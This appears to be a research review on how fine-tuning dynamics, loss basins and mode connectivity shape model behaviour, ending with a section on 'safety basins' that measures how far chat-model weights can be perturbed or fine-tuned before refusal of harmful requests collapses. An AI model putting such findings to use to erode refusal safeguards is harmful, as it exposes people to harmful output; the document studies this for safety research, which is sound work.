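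Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, works out the general version for models whose output is linear in their weights. Some directions in weight space change the model's answers to the training examples, and training corrects these quickly. Other directions leave those answers alone but change the answers to new inputs, as the difference w₁ − w₂ does. Only weight decay acts on them. Each training step shrinks the starting difference along such a direction by a fraction of about

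ηλ/(1 − β),

where η is the learning rate and β, the momentum, is the share of the previous step that carries over into the next. With η = 0.01, λ = 0.01 and β = 0.9, the fraction is one in a thousand, and the difference halves about every 700 steps. In networks that learned addition on a clock face, Kim found that the delay before they did well on new sums varied with these settings almost exactly as predicted. The theory doesn't cover networks that form new features along the way, or the adaptive optimisers that language models use.

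Weight decay can erase a good deal of a starting difference over a long pretraining run, but very little during fine-tuning. AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, follows the gradient and also multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step. With a learning rate (η) of 0.00001 and a weight decay (λ) of 0.1, both ordinary values for fine-tuning, each step removes one part in a million. After 10,000 steps, about 99% of a starting difference would remain if nothing else acted on it.

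The valley doesn't have to be perfectly flat, either. Where the loss is roughly quadratic, plain gradient descent leaves a fraction

e^(−(h + λ)T)

of a starting difference, where h is the curvature of the loss in that direction and T is the sum of all the step sizes. Take λ = 0.01 and T = 5. In the two-weight example the curvature along the sum of the weights is 2, and only 0.004% of a difference in the sum survives. With a curvature of 0.01, 90% survives, nearly as much as the 95% in a flat direction. If the curvature is −1, as it is at the top of the hump in the double well, a difference grows about 140-fold for as long as both runs stay near the top. One model can have directions of all these types, so the same training can erase some of what distinguishes two checkpoints, preserve some of it and magnify the rest.

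The weights keep their starting position along a direction that the data barely constrain, whether or not the model fits the data perfectly. This also helps with an objection about scale. *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that language models have far more training text than they can fit exactly, so results about perfect fits don't apply to pretraining. Fine-tuning uses much less data, so it is closer to the setting of those results.

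### Large steps and the edge of stability

Real training takes steps of finite size, and a large step can raise the loss. On the curve ½Sx², where S is the curvature, a step of size η changes x to (1 − ηS)x. If S is greater than 2/η, the multiplier is below −1, so x switches sides and moves farther from the minimum with each step. The step size therefore affects which minima can be attractors. In the double well, the curvature at +1 and −1 is 2, so neither is an attractor when the step size is above 1.

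Sharpness is the curvature of the loss in the most sharply curved direction. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained networks on all their data at every step and found that the sharpness tends to rise until it reaches 2/η, where η is the step size, and then hovers there. With a step size of 0.01, it levels off at about 200. The loss then jumps up and down from one step to the next but still falls over longer periods.

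On a quadratic curve, such a run would diverge. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) explains why this doesn't happen in real networks. As the weights swing across a valley, the swings push them towards a stretch where the valley is less sharply curved, and there the swings die down. The paper also derives a smooth path, the central flow, that the run follows on average. Under gradient flow, the loss only falls. In these runs it can rise on a single step, but it falls steadily along the central flow, at least when every step uses all the data.

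Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, adapted the idea to random batches and AdamW. They examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 pretraining runs of language models with up to 787 million weights. Training was often at the edge, but it left when the learning rate fell far enough or the batches were small. Fine-tuning typically uses low learning rates, so it may spend much of its time away from the edge. Cai and colleagues also found some downward curvature throughout pretraining. The checkpoints were therefore not at a minimum of even the pretraining loss, so pretraining had not brought them to the simplest kind of attractor, a single minimum point.

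The learning rate in pretraining also affects the checkpoint that fine-tuning starts from. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) reports that in the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo-2, an open language model, sharpness fell early in pretraining, then rose through the rest of it and the stage after. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) finds that lowering the learning rate towards the end of pretraining makes the model sharper, and that sharpness partly determines how far the model's internal features drift in fine-tuning. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), models pretrained with higher learning rates and a shorter final decay struck a better balance between learning new tasks and forgetting old ones. Sharpness is a matter of degree, so it can influence fine-tuning without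 the checkpoint being on one side or the other of a boundary.

### Noise

Random batches make each training step noisy, and this noise can carry a run out of a basin. If the noise is equally strong everywhere and in all directions, the rate of escape is proportional to e^(−ΔL/D), where ΔL is the height of the barrier and D is the strength of the noise. A barrier of 10D reduces the rate by a factor of about 22,000, and a barrier of 20D reduces it by a factor of about 485 million. *Power-law escape rate of SGD* (2021) argues that the strength of batch noise changes with the weights, and derives a power law instead of an exponential.

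Given unlimited time, noise can remove the effect of the starting point. Without noise, two runs in the double well end up together only if they start on the same side of zero. *Synchronization by noise* (2014) proves that if both runs receive the same random pushes, they end up together even from different wells, so under this type of noise the two basins disappear in the long run. But at least one of the runs has to cross the barrier first, which may take far longer than any training run lasts.

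Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, observed this in small networks that classify handwritten digits. They took checkpoints along a noisy run and continued training from each one without noise, so that the network settled to the bottom of whichever valley it was in. Early checkpoints ended up in different valleys. Checkpoints from after a certain point, which they call the freezing time, all led to models that made much the same mistakes. Higher learning rates and smaller batches delayed freezing.

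In these networks, where a run finished could be predicted well from the valley it was in at the freezing time, but poorly from the valley where it began. If language models behave similarly, the pretrained checkpoint's influence on the fine-tuned model depends largely on whether pretraining has already passed the freezing time for the loss used in fine-tuning. The low learning rates of fine-tuning make the noise weak, so a run is more likely to stay in the valley where it starts.

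Noise can also erase information about where in a valley training started. For example, the loss (uv − 1)² depends only on the product of two weights. Gradient flow, which has no noise, never changes u² − v², so it preserves that information about the starting point. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) showed that standard networks have many such conserved quantities, and *Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) derived them for the attention layers of transformers, the networks behind language models. These quantities don't affect the model's current outputs, but they can affect how it learns. The models (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) have the same product, but if a developer trains both towards a new target, the product at first changes about fifty times as fast in the second.

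Ziyin and colleagues prove that batch noise drives quantities of this type towards a balance that doesn't depend on where training starts. Their result doesn't extend to the two-weight example. Suppose the answer to the input (1, 1) is 0.9 in one batch and 1.1 in the next. Each gradient still changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. A checkpoint's responses to requests that the fine-tuning data don't cover also stay the same, as long as training doesn't change them indirectly.

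### A rule that changes during training

A textbook system follows one fixed rule, so its current state is enough to predict what it will do next. In training, the weights alone may not be enough, because optimisers with momentum also store a velocity, which is a running average of past gradients. In the double well, with a step size of 0.1 and a momentum of 0.9, a weight that starts at 0.2 with zero velocity ends at +1. With a starting velocity of −0.1, the same weight crosses zero at the fifth step and ends at −1. The basins are therefore regions in a larger space that includes velocity as well as the weights. Developers avoid this complication if they begin fine-tuning with a fresh optimiser, because every checkpoint then starts with zero velocity.

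The rule itself also changes, as the learning rate follows a schedule and one set of data replaces another. Mathematicians deal with changing rules by means of pullback attractors. They fix the time at which they observe the system, start it earlier and earlier, and ask where it has got to by that time. For example, let

dx/dt = t − x,

so that x chases a target moving at constant speed. The solution is x = t − 1 plus a remainder that fades like e^(−t). No fixed point attracts x, but all runs that began long enough ago are now close to t − 1, and they have forgotten where they started.

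Fine-tuning, though, has a definite first step and often lasts only a few thousand steps. A pullback attractor describes the result only if the starting point stops affecting the model within that time, and a falling learning rate makes this harder. If the rate halves every thousand steps, the sum of the step sizes stays below a fixed limit, so part of the difference between two starting points remains however long training continues. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) disturbed fine-tuning runs of small language models and found that earlier disturbances left the resulting models farther apart.

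Reinforcement learning adds another complication, because the model produces its own training data. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request with probability p, and the grader awards 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else. Gradient ascent on the average reward then raises the log-odds of refusal at the rate p(1 − p). Starting from p = 0.1, the model reaches even odds after about 13 units of time. Starting from p = 0.0001, it takes about 10,000, because the model rarely produces a refusal for the grader to reward. Fewer than 1% of 64-answer batches would contain one. Training moves both checkpoints toward always refusing, but in a run of ordinary length only the first would get there.

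With a fixed grader, training still steadily increases the reward. If the grader is also a model that learns from the answers it grades, the two may have no common loss to reduce, and training can then cycle. For example, if x stands for the model and y for the grader, the rule dx/dt = y, dy/dt = −x moves the pair around a circle forever.

### What carries over from dynamics

Defenders of the basin picture can reply that valleys and basins are compatible. A loss may have several valleys, and the start then determines both which valley a run enters and where along it the run stops. In the digit networks of Yang and colleagues, for example, runs from the same start with different random batches finished in distinct clusters with barriers between them. The third view is therefore better as an account of what happens within a valley than as a claim that boundaries don't exist.

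A network's behaviour may also stabilise while its weights keep changing. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022) argues that some properties of a trained network can approach the same statistical distribution from any starting weights, even though the weights keep moving and still depend on where they started. Refusal rate could be such a property, in which case an experimenter could describe its long-run behaviour without finding an attractor in weight space.

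Fractal boundaries also appear in neural network training. Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, repeatedly trained a network with one hidden layer of 16 neurons, using a different pair of learning rates each time, one for each layer of weights. The loss settled for some pairs and diverged for others. On a map of all the pairs, the boundary between the two outcomes showed new detail at every magnification, over more than ten powers of ten. It was fractal in all six versions of the experiment, including one with random batches.

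*Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025) looks for similar boundaries in small relatives of today's language models and estimates their dimensions at 1.17 to 1.98. In a plane, these dimensions correspond to uncertainty exponents between 0.83 and 0.02. At an exponent of 0.02, setting the learning rates ten times more precisely would reduce the share of uncertain outcomes by only about 5%. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) obtained such a boundary just by giving a simple loss a cosine ripple strong enough to create extra dips.

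However, these boundaries mostly lie in the space of training settings, while the question about checkpoints concerns the space of starting weights. Sohl-Dickstein came closest to testing the starting point when he varied the average of the initial weights along with the learning rate. Even that experiment only distinguished runs that converged from runs that diverged. A developer notices a diverging run and starts again with a lower learning rate, but two fine-tuned models that differ in safety may have equally smooth loss curves. Part of the boundary is also smooth rather than fractal, because when the first layer's learning rate is very small, only the output layer learns and the task becomes ordinary linear regression.

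## Do fine-tuning runs from one checkpoint end in the same loss basin?

Suppose a developer fine-tunes one checkpoint twice on the same data and changes only the seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the order of the examples. If the two models end in the same loss basin, events before fine-tuning probably determined the basin; if not, chance during fine-tuning helped determine it.

### Measuring a loss barrier

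For two models with weights A and B, mixed in the proportions α and 1 − α, the loss barrier is the largest value, over all α from 0 to 1, of

L(αA + (1 − α)B) − αL(A) − (1 − α)L(B).

The barrier between two models is the largest amount by which any mixture's loss exceeds the weighted average of the two end losses. If the end losses are 0.30 and 0.34 and the excess is greatest halfway, where the loss is 0.75, the barrier is 0.75 − 0.32 = 0.43. In the double well, the loss is −0.25 at both −1 and +1 and rises to zero between them, so the barrier is 0.25. Two models have linear mode connectivity when the barrier between them is close to zero.

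Some researchers subtract the plain average of the two end losses, as *BUMP* (2026) does in its definition. The two formulas give similar results when the ends have nearly equal losses, which *BUMP*'s definition assumes. But if the loss climbs steadily from 0.10 at one end to 0.90 at the other, the weighted formula gives a barrier of zero and the plain one gives 0.40. The choice of formula therefore matters when comparing a good model with a poor one.

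### Curved paths and straight ones

In 2018, Garipov et al. and Draxler et al. separately found that curved paths of low loss generally connect independently trained networks. This fits the finding that minima often form connected sets. However, the straight line between two independently trained networks usually crosses a region of higher loss.

According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), straight low-loss paths between networks are common when the networks shared their early training or when one network's weights are rearranged to match the other's. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues demonstrated the effect of shared training in 2020 by copying a partly trained network and training the copies on different random batches. When the copies had shared an early phase of training, they ended up with no loss barrier between them.

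Fine-tuned copies of a pretrained checkpoint share a very long phase of training, so they are more likely to connect than models trained separately, as *Task Vector Descent* (2026) points out. The fine-tuned image models in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* connected, while networks trained from scratch had loss barriers between them even when they began from the same random weights. *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026) reports a measured barrier of zero for every pair of runs tested with CLIP, a model that matches images to text. Each run used a different tiny training set.

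Model merging, in which developers average the weights of several fine-tuned models to combine their skills, relies on the same expectation. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, states that fine-tuning typically changes the weights so little that the model stays in the pretrained model's loss basin. However, *Task Vector Descent* notes that nothing guarantees that arbitrary fine-tuned models will merge safely.

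### Barriers that come from the order of the neurons

A loss barrier can separate two models that compute the same function. For example, a network with two neurons could output max(0, ux) + max(0, vx), where x is the input and u and v are weights. With u = 1 and v = −1, it outputs the absolute value of x. With u = −1 and v = 1, it computes the same function, because the neurons have swapped weights. But averaging the two models' weights gives u = v = 0, and the resulting model always outputs 0. If the training examples are x = 1 and x = −1, both with the answer 1, and the loss is the mean squared error, the two original models have zero loss and the averaged model has a loss of 1.

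This freedom to reorder neurons is called permutation symmetry. A layer with ten neurons has 3,628,800 possible orders, so two networks trained from different random weights have almost no chance of ending up with the same order. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2023) developed ways to reorder one network's neurons to match another's. *BUMP* reports that they obtained a zero barrier between separately trained networks this way.

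Transformers have other symmetries, and *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses them to reduce or remove barriers that remain after reordering alone. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) extends the approach to independently trained language models with up to about a billion weights. It adjusts both models to fit a shared straight path between them.

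A loss barrier between models from two separate pretraining runs is weak evidence that they behave differently, because their neurons may just be in a different order. Fine-tuned copies of one checkpoint inherit the same order, so a barrier between them needs another explanation.

### The effect of changing a single weight

Two runs with different seeds receive different batches at every step, so their separation could come from the accumulating differences in data or from a tendency of training to magnify any small difference. For *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues isolated the second cause with a procedure they call spawn-and-perturb:

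1. Train a network up to a chosen step.
2. Make two copies and add a small disturbance to the weights of one.
3. Train both copies to the end on identical batches in an identical order.
4. Measure the barrier between the finished models, the distance between their weights and the similarity of their internal features.

Without a disturbance, the copies finish identical. The disturbance was either random noise or a push in the direction of one extra training step. Kwok and colleagues expressed its size as a percentage of the scale of the network's initial random weights.

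They began with ResNet-20, a small image network trained from scratch to sort pictures into ten categories. At the start of training, a disturbance of 0.01% reliably led to a large barrier. They then confined the disturbance to fewer and fewer weights, and found that changing a single weight was enough. That change was much smaller than the rounding differences that hardware can introduce by itself.

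After only 0.5% of training, or about 125 of 25,000 steps, the same disturbances produced much smaller barriers. Halfway through, only very large disturbances, of 10%, produced any barrier. Raising the learning rate more slowly at the start and using a wider network with fewer layers each made early training more stable, but even together they did not eliminate the instability. Reordering the neurons did not lower the barriers, and the separated networks also had less similar internal features, so Kwok and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned different functions.

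Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than networks trained from scratch. They pretrained a larger network, ResNet-50, on one image dataset and fine-tuned it on another. When fine-tuning started from late checkpoints, disturbances of up to 1% led to barriers of no more than 0.01. A checkpoint from 0.24% of the way through pretraining behaved more like a network trained from scratch.

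The stable runs still moved apart in weight space. When a network trained on a hundred categories was fine-tuned on ten, a 0.001% disturbance at the start of fine-tuning left the final models 39.4 units apart, and a 0.1% disturbance left them 39.5 apart. The loss barrier between them was zero in both cases. So models can share a loss basin even though their weights have moved apart, and the distance between them can be much the same whatever the size of the initial difference.

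This doesn't match the simplest prediction from chaotic dynamics, which is that a small difference close to a given path should grow in proportion to e^(kt), where t is time and k is a constant rate. A disturbance a hundred times larger should then stay a hundred times larger. Kwok and colleagues found that neither the distance between the weights nor the barrier grew exponentially. The name "butterfly effect" still fits the extreme sensitivity at the start.

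Sensitivity can also return, or persist, well after the first steps. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) disturbed a language model with about 77 million weights at various points in a 5,000-step pretraining run, then trained the disturbed and undisturbed copies on the same batches for another 1,000 steps. The copies disagreed about the most likely next token 27% of the time after a disturbance at step 2,000, and 1% to 1.5% of the time after one at step 4,000.

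The average loss barely reflected these differences. In a short test from step 2,000, a disturbance of one part in 100,000 changed 28 of 200 answers to questions about everyday physical situations, yet both copies got 56% right. Changes to the optimiser's stored averages had about as much effect as changes to the weights. Liu and colleagues saw a similar but weaker pattern in OLMo-1B, an open language model, where the copies disagreed about 2.3% of the time. They studied pretraining and did not report barriers, so their results don't establish that these models left a shared loss basin. But equal loss and accuracy are poor evidence that two models behave alike.

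### Longer pretraining and stability

The image results suggest that longer pretraining fixes the loss basin more firmly, but the language results from Kwok and colleagues do not. They fine-tuned MultiBERT, a version of BERT, from checkpoints saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. On two of the five tasks, the last checkpoint gave the largest barriers. On one of those two, judging whether a sentence answers a question, the last checkpoint also gave the most accurate fine-tuned model, at 91% against 89% and 84%, so better performance did not bring greater stability.

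OLMo-1B followed the same pattern when fine-tuned on school mathematics problems from checkpoints at 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. Later checkpoints led to higher barriers. An image transformer with an extra round of training on labelled pictures also had barriers about ten times as high as those of a same-size model without it. These comparisons involve few checkpoints, and each fine-tuning result averages only two runs. They are enough to refute a general rule that more pretraining means more stability, but not to establish the opposite rule.

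They also weaken Kirk's inference that longer pretraining makes fine-tuning more consistent. Kirk compared BERT with RoBERTa, which differ in pretraining methods as well as pretraining length. The MultiBERT and OLMo comparisons each follow a single model through pretraining, although the learning rate also changes during training.

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found a related drop in performance. They took OLMo-1B checkpoints with different amounts of pretraining and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. The base model kept improving with more pretraining, but the fine-tuned model was up to 3% worse at following instructions after 3 trillion tokens than after 2.3 trillion. Across several standard tests, the 3-trillion-token model did about as well as one pretrained on 1.5 trillion. They call this catastrophic overtraining.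 It appeared beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens in OLMo-1B, but not in the 7-billion-weight OLMo models they tested, which were pretrained on up to 3 trillion.

Their explanation is that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to changes in its weights. They tested this on small models with 15 to 90 million weights, pretrained on 4 to 128 billion tokens. Adding random noise of a fixed size and fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate both raised the loss on general text more in models with longer pretraining. At first, the base model improved faster than this damage grew, but beyond a certain amount of pretraining the damage grew faster, so further pretraining made the modified model worse.

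*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* suggests that the direct cause may be the falling learning rate rather than the length of pretraining. The language model SmolLM3-3B had a constant learning rate for most of its pretraining, and its sharpness stayed level during that time. When the developers lowered the rate near the end, sharpness rose steeply, and fine-tuned copies began to forget more. By the paper's own account, this evidence is partly correlational. Springer and colleagues' small models all finished with a learning rate of zero, so a fall in the rate cannot by itself explain the differences among them. But the models with longer schedules also spent more steps at low rates, so the two possible causes cannot be fully separated.

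Greater sensitivity does not by itself create a barrier. On the loss curve ½Sx², the models at x = −1 and x = +1 both have a loss of S/2, and the mixture halfway between them has a loss of zero. Raising S makes the loss more sensitive to a change in x, but the two models still share a basin. Springer and colleagues' results and the barriers in *The Butterfly Effect* are therefore separate findings. Kwok and colleagues speculate that both arise because a model can fit its pretraining text so closely that it becomes brittle.

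### Two groups of BERT models

A barrier matters for safety only if models on opposite sides of it behave differently. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* provides the clearest evidence that they can. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues studied 100 copies of BERT that McCoy, Min and Linzen had fine-tuned for earlier work. The copies differed only in their seeds, which set the data order and the random initial weights of a new output layer.

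The task, MNLI, is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. A model can do well by checking whether the sentences share most of their words. The HANS test checks for this shortcut with pairs such as "The judge thanked the witness" and "The witness thanked the judge", where the words are the same but the second sentence does not follow from the first. McCoy and colleagues had found that models with similar MNLI scores could score very differently on such pairs.

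Juneja and colleagues asked whether barriers on ordinary MNLI examples would reveal the difference. They measured the convexity gap, their name for the largest barrier between any two points on the line joining two models. It can reveal a ridge that the ordinary barrier misses. If the losses at five evenly spaced points are 0.30, 0.20, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.30, the barrier between the ends is zero, because nothing rises above 0.30. But the loss rises by 0.10 between the two dips, so the convexity gap is 0.10.

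Grouping the models by convexity gap put 88 in one cluster and 12 in the other. The models in the smaller cluster mostly ignored word order. Those in the larger cluster relied more on sentence structure, but they also used shortcuts, such as treating any complete phrase within a true sentence as true. Juneja and colleagues also found clusters on two other tasks, recognising duplicate questions (QQP) and judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA).

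| Task | Ordinary test, larger cluster | Ordinary test, smaller cluster | Unusual examples, larger cluster | Unusual examples, smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (accuracy) | 84.4% | 83.9% | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP (F1 score) | 0.879 | 0.872 | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA (correlation with correct labels) | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.537 | 0.576 |

On MNLI, the clusters differ in accuracy by half a percentage point on ordinary examples and by about 20 points on word-overlap examples. Someone choosing between these models by ordinary accuracy could easily miss the second gap. Even the larger cluster does badly on HANS, though, where random guessing would give 50%.

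The other tasks offer weaker support. On QQP, the clusters differ only slightly on unusual examples, and they differ more on ordinary scores relative to the spread within each cluster. On CoLA, the smaller cluster is a single model out of 48, and it did better than the rest on unfamiliar sentences, so being outside the main basin is not always a bad sign.

Juneja and colleagues also followed the QQP models during fine-tuning. Some models near the edge of the smaller cluster drifted towards the larger one, but models near the centre of either cluster became more firmly part of it. Of the experiments on loss basins, this one comes closest to showing basins of attraction, because members of a group drew together as the groups separated. Fine-tuning lasted only three passes through the data, so the models that stayed in their cluster might still have left it with more training.

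### How much a loss basin reveals about behaviour

Even on MNLI, a model's cluster only partly predicts its HANS score. HANS scores in the larger cluster have a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points for ordinary accuracy. With 88 models in one cluster and 12 in the other, the means and standard deviations imply that cluster membership accounts for only about 29% of the variance in HANS scores, and the rest is between models in the same cluster.

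A barrier between two models may be a more reliable sign that they use different methods than the absence of a barrier is that they use the same one. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* by Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), the work on image models from which Kirk's argument began, links a lack of linear connectivity to reliance on different features of the input. But models with no barrier between them can still disagree, as the two models in the flat valley did on an unseen input.

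Juneja and colleagues found curved paths connecting even the BERT clusters, along which the MNLI loss stayed nearly constant. Performance on HANS got worse along these paths, so the behaviour of interest can change even when the training loss barely does. The researchers also found that ordinary distance between the weights strongly separated the clusters, and they raised the possibility that this distance matters more than the barrier in determining which shortcuts a model uses.

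The random output layer appears to cause much of the clustering. BERT needs a new, randomly initialized output layer for each classification task. When Juneja and colleagues trained this layer alone before fine-tuning the whole network, the convexity gaps became much smaller and the strong clustering disappeared. A chat model normally keeps its pretrained output layer, so its fine-tuning runs lack this source of early divergence. Data order can still matter, since the CoLA runs apparently all began with the same output layer and one still ended up apart from the others.

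Longer pretraining may remove the clusters without removing the barriers. Fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa did much better on HANS and formed no clear groups, but the convexity gaps between them were about as large as those between the BERT models. This result only partly supports Kirk's assumption that RoBERTa's fine-tuned copies are connected.

### Larger models and chat models

The studies of barriers that also examined unusual behaviour used small classifiers, which choose from a few labels and never have to refuse a request. Research on merging provides some evidence about larger models. In *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, Yang, Si and colleagues (2026) mixed two chat versions of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. The Instruct version answers quickly, and the Thinking version reasons at length first. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests was 78.4% for the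 Instruct version and 88.2% for the Thinking version. Mixtures with 30%, 50% and 70% of the Thinking version scored 81.0%, 85.3% and 89.9%.

The 30% mixture scored 0.3 points below the weighted average of the two ends, and the other two mixtures scored above it, so these results show almost no barrier in mathematical ability. Results for a second pair of models, with about 7 billion weights each, were less smooth. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the two ends scored 20.0% and 43.3%, and the halfway mixture scored 20.0%, about 12 points below their average. But that exam has only 30 problems, and overall, across the five tests, every mixture of this pair beat the weighted average.

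Two models can have weights that point in nearly the same direction without sharing a loss basin. Yang and colleagues infer that the two Qwen3-4B models share a basin because the cosine similarity of their weights is above 0.99 in every layer. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) But if we add a second weight to the double well that has no effect on the loss, the models (−1, 100) and (1, 100) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, and the barrier between them is still 0.25. Large weights that two models share can outweigh a small but important difference in the cosine similarity, so the accuracy of the mixtures is better evidence than the similarity of the weights.

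In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) measured behaviour, rather than loss, along straight lines between small trained add-ons. Each add-on left the model's weights unchanged and added one fixed vector to the model's internal state at each layer to produce a particular behaviour, such as answering in French, in bullet points or like a pirate. The researchers trained add-ons for the same behaviour from different seeds, mixed them, and tested whether the mixtures still produced it. The 18 models had from 0.5 billion to about 27 billion weights, and most already had instruction training.

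Across 369 such lines and ten behaviours, the weakest mixture on the typical line kept 100% of the behaviour its two ends had gained. The two ends could point in different directions, with an average cosine similarity as low as 0.13 in one model. Mixtures also worked when the training signals differed. For French, German and Spanish, Gröger and colleagues trained one add-on on machine translations and another to imitate the model's answers when it was told to use that language. All 33 pairs connected, and the weakest mixture in each kept at least 86% of the gain.

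These results suggest that separate runs from one model reach a single connected region for simple behaviours. But training an add-on is far more restricted than full fine-tuning. An add-on for a model with 1.5 billion weights has about 40,000 adjustable numbers, and the model's neurons cannot reorganise because the rest of the model stays frozen. The behaviours also involved language, style and simple rules, not harmful requests.

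Gröger and colleagues also took a flat slice through three separately trained add-ons for one behaviour and measured how much of the slice still produced that behaviour at half strength or more. In OLMo-2-7B, this share averaged 13% after 449 billion tokens of pretraining, 40% in the final base model and about 80% after post-training. By this measure, further training made the behaviours more tolerant of changes to the add-on, whereas Springer and colleagues found that longer pretraining made general performance more fragile when the weights changed. The two findings are compatible because they concern different changes and different outcomes.

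*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) applies linear mode connectivity analysis to safety training and examines how a model's internal responses to safe and unsafe inputs separate, but it uses a synthetic setting rather than a chat model. None of these experiments measures both the loss barrier between fully fine-tuned chat models and how those models respond to harmful requests.

An experiment that did so would need to measure refusal on the mixtures as well as loss. In the toy model whose refusals depend on a weight that training never changes, models in the same loss basin can differ in whether they refuse. Runs from a single checkpoint would all have the same value of that weight, so they would agree perfectly on whether to refuse. This would show that the seed had little effect on refusal, but only runs from different checkpoints could show the effect of the starting point.

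## How far can the weights move before refusal fails?

Once a developer releases the weights of a chat model, other people compress and fine-tune them. Each change moves the weights away from where safety training left them. How far they can move before the model stops refusing harmful requests depends strongly on the direction.

### The safety basin

The idea of a safety basin comes from Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*. They took four chat models (LLaMA2-7B-chat, LLaMA3-8B-instruct, Mistral-7B-instruct and Vicuna-7B) and moved the weights of each in random directions. For a random direction d, the new weights of layer i are

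θᵢ + α|θᵢ| · dᵢ/|dᵢ|,

where θᵢ stands for the layer's original weights and the bars denote length. An α of 0.1 moves every layer by 10% of its own length, so models whose weights differ in scale can be compared. At each step along the direction, Peng and colleagues gave the model the same 80 requests from AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests, and searched the answers for stock phrases of refusal.

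In all four models, refusal hardly changed within some distance of the original weights, then collapsed abruptly beyond that distance. The width and depth of this flat region differed between models. The region was wider in the 13-billion-weight version of LLaMA2 than in the 7-billion-weight version. The pattern was the same with a second set of harmful requests and when another language model judged the answers.

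At the far ends of the range, with α at 0.5 or −0.5, LLaMA2 produces strings of disconnected words, which a search for refusal phrases counts as failures to refuse. But refusal can fail well before the model becomes incoherent. At −0.25 it answered a harmful request in fluent English and still solved a simple arithmetic problem. At +0.25 it refused the same request, so the distance at which refusal fails need not be the same in both directions.

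### What the VISAGE score measures

Peng and colleagues turned the landscape into a single number, VISAGE. If S(α) is the percentage of harmful requests that the model fails to refuse, then

VISAGE = average of 100 − S(α), over points where S(α) < 100,

with α drawn evenly from −0.5 to 0.5. They averaged the result over three random directions. LLaMA3 came first, followed by LLaMA2, Mistral and Vicuna. Before any perturbation, all four failed to refuse at most 2.5% of AdvBench's 520 requests, so an ordinary test barely separates them.

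The score is meant to predict how well refusal will survive fine-tuning, but the original evidence is a comparison of two models. After fine-tuning on a small harmful data set, LLaMA2, which scored 85.3, complied with 85.2% of harmful requests, and Vicuna, which scored 73.3, complied with 89.2%. The higher-scoring model kept slightly more of its refusals, but both lost most of them. When the data also included safe examples, both models still refused almost all harmful requests.

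In a later comparison, the model that started with the higher VISAGE score complied with more harmful requests after fine-tuning. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned two chat models on harmless instructions. Qwen-2.5-7B started with a score of 78.5 and LLaMA-3.1-8B with 67.7, but after fine-tuning Qwen complied with 12.7% of harmful requests and LLaMA with 9.8%. They set the range of α separately for each model, so scores from different models may not be comparable. Within each model, the score fell as refusal weakened, to 57.0 for Qwen and 52.8 for LLaMA.

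Oddly, the formula also leaves out every point where refusal has failed completely. Suppose one model refuses everything up to an α of 0.1 in either direction, another does so up to 0.4, and neither refuses anything beyond those limits. Taken literally, the formula gives both models 100. If it included the points of complete failure, they would score 20 and 80. Peng and colleagues accordingly describe VISAGE as an average depth and leave a measure of width to future work, although Bach and colleagues treat VISAGE as a measure of volume.

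The score also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. Removing it cut an older Mistral model's score from 74.1 to 20.8.

### Regions for other abilities

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, extended the method to general knowledge, mathematics and programming. They added random noise of the same size to every weight. Nearly all random directions gave the same result, so they called it the most-case landscape. In their account, pretraining creates a broad region in which basic abilities survive, and later training creates nearby, often narrower regions for safety, mathematics and code. The safety region was about as broad as the basic one in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but much narrower in a Mistral model of similar size. Programming was more fragile. In Qwen2.5-7B, the programming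 score fell from 88% to 80% with noise of 0.003 per weight, to 45% at 0.005 and to zero at 0.006.

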